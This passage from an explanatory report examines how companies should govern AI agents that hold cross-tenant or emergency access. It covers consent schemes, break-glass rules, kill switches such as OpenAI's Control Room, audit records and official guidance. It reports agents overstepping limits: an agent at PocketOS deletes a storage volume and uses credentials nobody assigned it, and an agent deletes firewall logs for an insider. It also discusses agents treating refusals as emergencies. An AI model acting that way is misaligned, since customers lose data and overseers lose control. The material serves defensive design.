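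No customer had knowingly given outsiders this access, and a customer who reviewed every permission in its own tenant would not have found it, because the authority existed in the provider's internal systems. A company that wants to know what an agent can reach across its tenants therefore has to test whether every interface rejects one tenant's credentials when they are used in another.

### Whose permission a cross-tenant job needs

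A provider's authority over its customers comes from what they have agreed to. Most customers expect routine maintenance when they sign up for a shared service, but they may not have agreed to let a model decide which of their tables to delete.

Some providers ask for specific consent before their staff look at customer data. Microsoft offers this for its Azure cloud under the name Customer Lockbox. If a support engineer cannot solve a problem with ordinary tools, the process works as follows:

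1. The engineer requests temporary access, which may also need a Microsoft manager's approval.
2. If the request involves customer data, Microsoft notifies the customer's designated approvers.
3. An approver can read the support ticket and then approves or denies the request.
4. Approval gives the engineer access for a stated period. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

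Microsoft does not ask the customer for approval first in certain emergencies, such as a major outage, or when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting. It also does not ask first when responding to legal demands for data.

The scheme is about access by Microsoft's engineers. Google has a comparable one and states explicitly how it treats software. Its Access Transparency logs show customers when Google staff view their content. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the logs leave out access by Google's standard automated systems because the code behind them has passed a security and privacy review by several people. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* applies the same exclusion to requests for customers' consent.

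The exclusion is reasonable for a fixed script. An AI agent might also qualify under this wording, although nobody can review in advance which records it will read. Under a literal reading, a customer could refuse a human engineer's request to read one table but never be told that an agent reads all of them. Providers should treat an agent's access to customer content as they treat an employee's, at least where the model chooses what to open.

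Microsoft has a different gap. According to its documentation, Lockbox for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, does not cover features that run on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service unless otherwise stated in the documentation for a feature.

Customers can also give consent once, in advance. Azure Lighthouse lets a service provider manage resources that belong to many customers, each with its own tenant. Mandal (2026), in *Managing Multi‑Tenant Azure Resource with SRE Agent and Lighthouse*, shows how a provider can use it to connect Azure SRE Agent to customers' systems. The provider writes a template that lists who gets which roles, and someone in the customer's tenant deploys it. The provider can then add the customer's systems to the agent's list.

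If 2,000 customers accept the template, a cross-tenant agent may have more access than any one of them could grant, but each part of that access comes from someone entitled to give it. Each customer still has to read the template carefully. In Mandal's example, the agent's identity receives three read-only roles, but the same template lets a named person at the provider give other software identities in the customer's tenant a role that can change resources. A customer who checked only the agent's entries would miss the more powerful grant.

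Accepting a template also approves access, not individual actions. Mandal describes the agent as making repairs with human approval, but an approver who works for the provider does not represent the customer.

For the add-on job, the invented company could ask customers about the deletions. A reviewer at the company would have 6,000 tables to check, while each customer would have about three, and the owner of the 1,400th tenant would probably recognise her own invoices. Some customers won't read the message. Miller (2026), an analyst who covers Microsoft, warns of alert fatigue even with Customer Lockbox, where requests are supposed to be rare. If a customer doesn't reply, the company could still hide a table, because the customer can reverse that, but it should not destroy a table that fixed code cannot match to the add-on.

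Asking each customer for consent works poorly for changes to software that all tenants share. If a flaw in that software let attackers move from one tenant to another, a customer who refused the repair would leave the others exposed. The company has to decide for everyone, and it can tell customers what it changed.

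## Emergency access and the power to stop a job

Controls that restrict access to production can also prevent engineers from repairing it. If a bad update makes the authorization system refuse every request, it also locks out the engineers who could fix it. Companies therefore keep a way to bypass normal authorization in an emergency, called break-glass access after fire alarms behind a pane of glass.

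### Google's rules for breaking the glass

Barrett and colleagues recommend these rules in Google's 2020 book:

- Few people can use the access, generally only the site reliability engineers who keep the service running.
- Emergency access that bypasses the usual checks on connections works only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security.
- The company closely monitors every use.
- The teams responsible for production test the access regularly, so that it works when they need it.

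Colleagues then review each use of break-glass access, perhaps at a weekly team meeting. Teammates know the work, so they can notice when someone repeatedly opens an unusual resource without much reason. If engineers keep using break-glass access for the same task, the company probably needs a safe command for it.

Restricting access to a few people can slow a recovery. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both took too long to resolve, partly because security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorization for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. A company can train many people to use emergency access and still let only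 those on call activate it.

Google is stricter with its foundational services, where even emergency access needs a second person. A security team then audits each grant by hand, which is feasible because there are so few. Google Cloud says the aim is to improve the ordinary administrative tools so that engineers need fewer grants.

This rule could lock Google out if the approval system failed, so Google lets an engineer sign in to a machine alone during a lockout, using keys kept offline. Google logs these sessions, but Barrett and colleagues warn that session transcripts can be hard to audit and that a knowledgeable insider can get around many recording tools. Physical control of the keys is therefore probably more important than logging.

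### How emergency access becomes routine

Hospitals use break-glass access too. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit into strict access rules. In a crisis, a doctor's need for information takes precedence over privacy.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital's patient record system. Staff normally got access through their roles but could use exception mechanisms to open other records. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used these mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and the reasons staff entered were often too uninformative to help.

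A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users, or 12,298 people, had authorized themselves to open records. They had opened roughly half of 100,000 patients' records this way. This may be the same hospital study, so it isn't necessarily independent evidence. Checking just one access to each of those 50,000 records, at one minute per check, would take about 833 hours.

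Many of the staff who used emergency access probably needed the records but had roles that didn't match their work, so these numbers don't show that staff were snooping. But when half the records have emergency accesses, an improper one is hard to notice.

Emergency access was much rarer in My Health Record, Australia's national system of health summaries. According to the national audit office, ANAO, patients can restrict who sees their records, and staff can override the restrictions in an emergency. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019), an article on the office's audit, reports 205 emergency accesses in March 2019, or 0.1% of all accesses. Patients had put an access code on only about 0.1% of records, so staff could nearly always open a record without an override.

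The same article reports that only 8.2% of the 205 emergency accesses, about 17, were to records with access controls. If so, staff used emergency access about 188 times when there was nothing to override. Accounts of the audit differ on what the 8.2% measures, so this breakdown is less certain than the total.

The contrast suggests that emergency access becomes routine when ordinary access doesn't fit the work. That is a danger for a company that moves nearly all its permissions from people to an agent. If engineers can no longer do common repairs through ordinary tools, they will use emergency access instead, and the weekly review will become too long for anyone to read properly.

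### Whether an agent may break the glass

*AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that AI agents increasingly help companies respond to outages. Sooner or later, an agent will find a repair that it lacks permission to make.

The argument for giving the automation emergency access is speed. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, an agent had diagnosed the problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and recommendation and replied with a one-sentence decision. If nobody had been awake, the diagnosis would have waited until morning.

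But the example also shows how much an agent can do without emergency powers. According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent saved time by investigating, and the engineer still chose what to do. However, this is one success, reported by a member of the team that runs the agent. An engineer woken at 2:46 a.m. may also accept whatever the agent recommends.

The main argument against giving an agent break-glass access is that the agent would decide for itself what counts as an emergency. Break-glass access is meant for cases where normal authorization wrongly blocks an action, but an agent trying to finish a task can treat any refusal as such a case. When the agent at PocketOS encountered a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. An attacker could also stage an emergency, for example by setting off many alarms, to get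 the agent to use powers it would normally lack.

Break-glass access also relies on deterrence. An engineer who uses it knows she will have to explain herself to her colleagues and could lose her job if she abused it. Reviewing an agent's use afterwards can help the company change its settings, but the prospect of review restrains a model much less than it restrains an engineer.

Suppose the invented company's shared database runs out of disk space at 3 a.m., and none of the 10,000 tenants can save an invoice. The monitoring system calls the engineer on duty and then her backup, but neither wakes up. By 3:14 the agent has found the cause and a huge table that looks like an old copy of customer records. Deleting the table would end the outage, but the agent would need break-glass access to do it.

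Let *W* be the cost of waiting until the engineers get up at 7, and *L* the loss if the table turns out to hold live data. If the agent is right, deleting the table avoids *W*. If it is wrong, the company suffers *L*, and the outage continues as well. With a probability *p* of being wrong, deletion has an expected cost of *p*(*W* + *L*), so it beats waiting only if:

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *L*)

Few customers write invoices at 3 a.m., so *W* might be $20,000. If *L* is $5 million, *p* must be below 0.4%. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the company would need a record of about 750 such decisions without a mistake, and its disks are unlikely ever to fill up at that hour so many times.

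The agent might instead attach a spare disk. If the worst result of a mistake were $20,000 of further disruption, acting would be better than waiting even if the agent were wrong up to half the time. The company can allow this step in advance as an ordinary permission, enforced by separate software, so the agent doesn't need emergency access. The same software should confirm the emergency from monitoring data that the agent can't change.

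Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if an attacker is copying customers' records. The company could let the agent cut the system's outside connections, which people can restore later. An attacker who wanted to shut down the service might try to trick the agent into cutting them, so the permission should last perhaps an hour and set off calls to several people.

Some companies have no safe holding action. If the customers were hospitals, cutting the connections could endanger patients. Such a company needs someone awake to respond to alarms. If three people on call each miss an alarm 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three miss one alarm in 1,000. The misses aren't independent if every call goes through the same phone network, so adding an engineer in another time zone who receives alarms another way may help more than adding a fourth person in the same city.

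An agent could do nearly everything useful at 3 a.m. with wide read access and a short list of reversible repairs. The remaining cases, which are unforeseen and often irreversible, most need a person. In a lockout, Google's arrangement also has the advantage that a program can't fetch a key from offline storage.

### How Facebook's engineers lost their way in

People can take over from automation only if they can still reach the systems. Facebook's engineers could not on October 4, 2021. Facebook (2021) explains what happened:

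1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the *backbone*, the network that links Facebook's data centres, disconnected all of it.
2. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its services, withdrew their own network addresses whenever they lost contact with the data centres. That was sensible if one location had a fault. This time every location lost contact, so nobody could find Facebook at all.
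4. Engineers could not connect to the data centres, because both the normal network and the separate one for emergencies were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages.
5. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres in person. Security measures made the buildings slow to enter and the equipment hard to modify.

Data Center Dynamics reports that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees could not get into their offices or use the company's security log-in.

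Switching everything back on at once could have caused more crashes. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have put electrical systems at risk. Facebook's engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually because they had practised in "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never practised losing the backbone.

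Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is reasonable as long as the event stays rare. A company that hands much more maintenance to agents should check whether such events are still rare.

Cloudflare ran into a similar dependency during its November 2025 outage. Customers had to pass Turnstile, its check for bots, to sign in to the dashboard where they control their settings. Turnstile was also down, so many could not sign in to make urgent changes. An emergency route around an agent is likewise useless if it depends on a system the agent has broken.

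Facebook's engineers were allowed to repair the network and lacked only a working route to it. Where only the automation has access, people may also lack permission, and they may never have done the work themselves. If the removal agent fails after 1,400 of the 2,000 tenants, an employee who is allowed to open only one tenant at a time would need 100 hours to finish the other 600 at ten minutes each.

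People who take over from the agent need to be able to stop it, see what it has changed and run a reviewed script that reverses the changes. They don't necessarily have to finish the job by hand. The invented company could create an emergency role that covers every tenant in the job. Nobody would normally hold this role, but two employees could activate it together through multi-party authorization. They should practise using it on test tenants before the job starts.

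### What stopping a job requires

Closing the window an agent is running in may not stop its work, because copies of the agent may continue elsewhere and other programs may still be carrying out its earlier requests. The company therefore has to take several steps to stop the removal job.

To revoke the job's credentials, the company first stops issuing new ones and then cancels the existing ones. Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it, so a one-hour token could keep working for the rest of the hour. Systems that carry out deletions should check for cancellation on every call. If the agent shares a service account with the billing system, revoking the account's access also stops billing, so an engineer may hesitate to do it. The agent may also have found credentials that nobody assigned to it, as happened at PocketOS, and those keep working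 after its own are revoked.

Revoking an agent's credential does not stop the work it has already queued. If the agent has placed 6,000 deletions in a queue, the program that carries them out one by one will keep running, because it uses its own credential. Each item in the queue should therefore carry the job's number, so that one command can block everything the job has requested. The same command should also stop scheduled tasks and any other agents that the first one started.

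**A stopped job should leave unfinished changes in a safe state.** The agent might have deleted some of the add-on's tables in tenant 700 while the tenant's settings still refer to them, so that the customer's pages show errors. A *transaction* prevents this within one database, because the database makes either all the changes in a group or none of them. Changes across several systems need a careful order. To move a customer's files, for example, the agent should copy them, check the copy and only then delete the originals, so that an interruption at any point loses no files. The job should also record each completed step somewhere else, so that the people who take over know where it stopped.

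The company may want two stop commands. A *pause* would let the agent finish the tenant it is working on, so that tenant isn't left half-changed. A *halt* would interrupt the agent immediately, which is better if it is deleting the wrong tables. Both should work even if the agent doesn't comply. Restarting should require fresh approval and begin slowly, because releasing the whole backlog at once could overload the system, as a sudden return of traffic threatened to do at Facebook.

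### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track all internal research jobs that use its models, including agents running in training and tests. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes this halt among the company's safeguards.

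凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a job through Control Room. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permission checks and reuses them briefly. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

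If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, jobs get no model output until it returns, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. This design suits research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and computing power. It would be less suitable for an agent repairing an outage, because a fault in the stopping system could prolong the outage. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its frontier models, while OpenAI's public services have separate means of shutdown.

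Refusing model output prevents an agent from choosing another step, but it doesn't by itself stop a script the agent has already started or a deletion a database has already accepted. A company that copied this design for its maintenance jobs would still have to revoke credentials and block queues.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the pace of the job:

| Job | Pace | Changes in 35 seconds |
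|---|---|---|
| Removal job with a limit of 30 tenants an hour | One tenant every two minutes | At most one tenant |
| Atlassian's deletion script | 38 sites a minute | About 22 sites |
| 1,000 copies of the removal agent | 100 tenants a minute | About 58 tenants |
| A Cloudflare configuration change in 2025 | 90% of servers within seconds | Nearly the whole network |

Cloudflare now releases most of its internal configuration changes gradually. No realistic stop is fast enough for a single destructive command like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Delayed deletion and separate backups have to protect against such commands. For a long series of smaller changes, a 35-second stop is adequate if the rate of changes is limited.

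In a long job, people usually lose far more time before they order the stop than the stop itself takes. At Atlassian, a customer reported a problem eight minutes after the script began, when it had deleted about 307 sites. If engineers had then ordered a halt that took 35 seconds, the script would have deleted about 330 sites instead of 883. But they did not confirm that the script was the cause until 08:53, almost an hour after it had finished.

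A support worker who receives such a report should therefore be able to pause a bulk deletion without first proving that it caused the problem. If the report had been a false alarm, Atlassian's customers would have kept an obsolete app for a few more hours. Pausing an agent that is restoring a failed service could do much more harm, so the engineer on call should make that decision.

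## Who answers for the job, and what the records must show

Once engineers have stopped the removal job, the customer in the 1,400th tenant will want to know who deleted her invoices. She can hold the company responsible, because she pays it to keep them. Assigning responsibility within the company is harder. Ana typed the request to remove the add-on, but she did not choose the table, and neither she nor any colleague could have opened 2,000 tenants at once. Blaming Ana seems wrong, but blaming nobody seems worse because it gives no one a reason to run the next job differently. Blaming the agent achieves little, since the company can't discipline it or make it pay for the loss.

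### Four people who might be responsible

Suppose Ana requested the job and Ben approved it. Carla owns the agent, so she chose its model, instructions and tools. David owns the shared system, including the interface that deletes tables. One fair way to divide the responsibility is to ask what each of them could have known and prevented.

| Person | Could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
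| Ana, who requested the job | The purpose, the list of tenants, and that some customers had altered the add-on | Asked the agent to hide tables instead of deleting them |
| Ben, who approved it | Whatever the request showed him | Refused until he had a list of tables |
| Carla, who owns the agent | How often it misjudged tables in tests | Tested it on the most altered tenants, or removed its delete tool |
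| David, who owns the system | That deletion was permanent | Kept every deleted table for 30 days |

Ana is responsible for the purpose and the list of tenants. If she had supplied a wrong list, as a team at Atlassian did, much of the fault would be hers. She is excused because she never asked for the deletion of invoices and could not have foreseen it in that tenant. Her lack of permission to delete the table herself does not excuse her. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to files across a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. He is plainly to blame for the deletion, even though he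 had no right to make it himself.

Ben's responsibility depends on when he approved the deletions. If he approved the whole job at the start, he could not have known about the invoices, but he knew he was approving permanent deletions that nobody had listed. He is much more responsible if he saw rows of invoices and approved the deletion anyway. If he had one afternoon to check 6,000 tables, whoever set that deadline is partly responsible.

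Carla could have known the agent's error rate. If it misjudged a table in, say, one of every 200 test tenants, she should have expected about ten mistakes in 2,000 tenants. She could not have known which tenants would suffer, but she can't claim the loss was unforeseeable.

David could have prevented the permanent loss without knowing anything about the agent, so he is the strongest candidate for responsibility for that part of the harm. But he may have a good defence. Perhaps for years only reviewed scripts had used his interface, and nobody told him that an agent would start using it. Or perhaps he asked for money to store deleted tables and a manager refused, in which case the manager is responsible.

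### One owner for each job

All four may have relied on one another. Ana assumed that Ben would check the tables, Ben assumed that Carla had tested the agent, and Carla assumed that David's system kept copies. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) list this "responsibility diffusion" among 13 risks that arise when companies divide work among several agents. Their main example is a customer who complains to several service agents. Each agent pays compensation within its own limit, but together the payments exceed the company's cap.

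Before the job starts, the company should therefore name one person who accepts the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend policies that define who is legally accountable for agents and who owns their risks. The named person needs the power to refuse the job, change the agent's tools and insist on delayed deletion, because otherwise she would be blamed for risks she couldn't control. For the removal job, she should probably be a manager above both Carla and David. Ana would still answer for her list, and Ben for what he approved.

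*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much governance their agents share. An organisation that governs every agent can change any part of the arrangement, but once its agents deal with other organisations' agents, some failures are beyond its control. The removal job never leaves the invented company's own systems, so the company could have changed every control that failed and can't claim that nobody was able to act.

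Each further delegation makes responsibility harder to trace. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation has to assign authority and responsibility as well as the task. They warn that in a long chain, each agent may pass on an instruction without questioning whether it makes sense, as long as it breaks no rule. They want stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. In the removal job, a firebreak could bar agents from deleting any batch of tables until the named owner has accepted responsibility for it.

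### What a record should contain

To divide responsibility in this way, the company has to be able to reconstruct what happened. Ma and colleagues attribute a failure to the interaction between roles only if the record shows where the roles met, how that contributed to the failure, which rule the outcome broke, and which recorded steps support the explanation. An entry for the invoices might look like this invented one:

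```
job:        removal-31
agent:      addon-cleaner, version 3.2
requester:  Ana
purpose:    ticket 5128, retire the add-on
approval:   Ben, 10:42, plan 7f3a, line 4,196
action:     delete table archive_2
target:     tenant 1,400
result:     18,204 rows removed at 10:43; copy kept for 30 days
```

Each agent needs its own name, because a shared account can't show which program acted. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and binding them to the user or system that operates it. The records should also identify the version of the model, instructions and tools the agent used, since the company may have replaced all three by the time a customer complains. Running the same version again may not reproduce a mistake, so the company should also keep what the agent read before it acted.

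The approval entry has to show what Ben approved. Here "7f3a" stands for a *cryptographic hash*, a code that software computes from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so an investigator can use it to confirm that the stored plan is the one Ben saw. The log should also show how many other requests he handled that day. NIST warns that fatigue from too many requests undermines the accountability approval was meant to provide. If Ben approved 120 tables in an hour, he averaged 30 seconds on each, and his name in the log is weak evidence that he looked at this table.

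The log must record the exact action and target. Barrett and colleagues suggest that engineers consider how they would show and justify an administrative action to a customer, because this leads them to write more useful logs. A customer would learn almost nothing from an entry that reads "ran clean-up in tenant 1,400". For a table of invoices, the log should contain the table's name and size but not the invoices, or someone could steal them from the log too.

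When an agent deletes a table, the software that carries out the deletion should write the log entry, not the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that systems hold any request to delete a log until a person has approved it. The agent's explanation belongs in a separate field, labelled as the agent's account. The explanation may be wrong, but a mismatch between it and the recorded action is a useful warning.

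Agents' reasoning also takes up much more space than these entries, and the agencies note that it is often repetitive. The company could keep the 6,000 short entries for years and discard the reasoning earlier, once customers have had time to notice a loss.

### Tickets that software can check

The purpose field contains a ticket number so that software can check it. Google tags events in its audit logs with a reference to a bug, ticket or customer case, a practice that Barrett and colleagues call *structured justification*. The check that helps an approver before an employee opens a customer's payment details also works afterwards, because a program can search the log for every access where the case belonged to a different customer. Barrett and colleagues consider structured justification key to auditing at Google's scale because it gives a central team context it would otherwise lack.

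The removal job weakens the check because ticket 5128 covers 2,000 tenants and so appears to justify opening any of them. The company should attach the approved list of tables to the ticket so that a program can compare each deletion with the list. The agent must not be able to create the ticket or edit the list, since it could then write its own justification. A perfect match proves only that the agent did what somebody had approved, so deleting the invoices table would pass the check if that table was on the list.

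### Choosing an auditor

Somebody therefore has to look at the deletions themselves. According to Barrett and colleagues, an auditor needs both context and objectivity, which are hard to combine. A teammate knows what an action does and why someone might need it, but she may be a friend of the person she is checking. An outside firm avoids that problem, but it may want the company to hire it again.

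Google divides auditing by purpose. Each team checks whether its own members follow good practice, for example when they use emergency access. A central group looks for intruders, because an attacker who moves from team to team may leave only a couple of odd entries in each team's log. The central group can also add *tripwires*, extra log events that few people know about, to reveal intruders early.

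The people who know the removal job best are on Carla's team, and they have the most to lose from a bad report. Nobody else does the work by hand. The company could pair a support engineer who knows what customers' invoices look like with an auditor who does not report to Carla, David or the job's named owner. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends arranging independent external auditors as part of preparing for incidents.

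A model can help search the log, but it may invent a problem or misread an entry. In Ma and colleagues' system, an auditing model must cite the recorded steps behind each finding. A program confirms that those steps exist, and a separate assessment checks whether they support the finding.

### What a sample can find

Auditors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose they check a share *s* of the deletions at random. Each bad deletion escapes with probability 1 − *s*. If there are *m* bad ones and they escape independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

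1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

For the 6,000 deletions in the removal job, this gives:

| Share checked | Deletions checked | Chance of finding a single bad deletion | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 5% | 40% |
| 26% | 1,560 | 26% | 95% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

At two minutes each, 300 checks take 10 hours and 1,560 take 52.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad deletion she sees. If she misses 30% of them, a 5% sample is equivalent to a perfect check of 3.5%, and her chance of catching at least one of ten bad deletions falls from 40% to 30%. Her chance also depends on what she samples. If she checks every table in 5% of the tenants, and all ten bad deletions are in one tenant, her chance of finding any is 5%.

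A clean sample doesn't rule out dozens of bad deletions. If 60 of the 6,000 deletions were bad, a 5% random sample would miss all of them about one time in 20. Auditors can do better by checking every table with recent changes or links to other records, then sampling the rest at random to look for bad deletions without those warning signs.

Sampling works best on jobs that repeat. If a nightly job makes ten bad changes every night, a 5% sample has a 97% chance of catching at least one within a week. Engineers can then correct the cause and reverse the earlier changes.

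An audit after the fact can't protect against irreversible changes. Even an auditor who checked all 6,000 deletions would learn about the invoices only after the agent had destroyed them.

Delayed deletion makes an audit more useful if the audit finishes before the delay ends. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten tables and auditors check a random 5% of all deletions. If they restored only the wrongly deleted tables in their sample, they would restore half a table on average. If finding one led them to check every deletion, they would have a 40% chance of restoring all ten, or four on average. That is still too few for customers' invoices, so someone has to check such tables individually before the agent destroys them.

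### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly covers agents that exceed their own limits, or users who exploit an agent's greater access. It offers much less on legitimate jobs that need more access than any employee has.

Researchers, companies and government institutes discussed how to manage agents at an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The principles they published begin with least privilege, and add that an agent's access should change with its task and that any increase should need explicit authorisation. This is sound advice, but the removal job's task covers 2,000 tenants, so even the least access it needs is more than any employee has. The participants also discussed agents that keep running after the authorising user's session ends, which is closer to the problem here. They concluded that organisations need a clear policy on whether such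 an agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh authorisation.

NIST has asked some of the right questions but has not yet answered them. In its February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues asked how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from many sources. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session page *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Ma and colleagues built a test for a related problem. The test lists what a requester may receive and counts any further disclosure as a failure.

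NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments and still invites feedback on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project has not yet published its planned practical guide. The latest post in NIST's blog series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), came out on October 27. The August post allows for binding an agent to a system instead of a user, which suits a nightly clean-up that nobody requests. It does not settle who may give that system more access than any person has.

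The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary and mainly concerns the training and testing of highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a *control incident* as an incident in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Deleting the invoices would probably qualify, since Ana asked the agent only to remove the add-on. Deleting firewall logs at the insider's request probably would not, because an adversary directed the agent. The definition helps separate a requester's fault from an agent's error, but it does not determine which employee should answer for the error.

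The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, comes closest to addressing agents that hold more authority than any one user. It warns about confused deputies and recommends checking the caller's identity and authorization on each request. The agencies say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that deleting critical records should require it. They accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, although Cuadron and Gupta's experiments give reason to doubt how much that adds.

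The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let an agent permanently delete customers' tables. The advice is defensible, but it gives little help to companies that already use agents for riskier tasks.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains a binding two-person rule, but for a different purpose. The article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under the two-person rule, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum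 where it would be disproportionate. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the match.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for biometric identification and other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 protects people whom a system might misidentify, regardless of how much access the system or its users have. An agent that tidies bookkeeping tables probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the rule wouldn't cover the removal job. The invented company could still adopt the rule for any table that might contain invoices. Two people would each check the rows before the agent deleted anything, and the log would name both.
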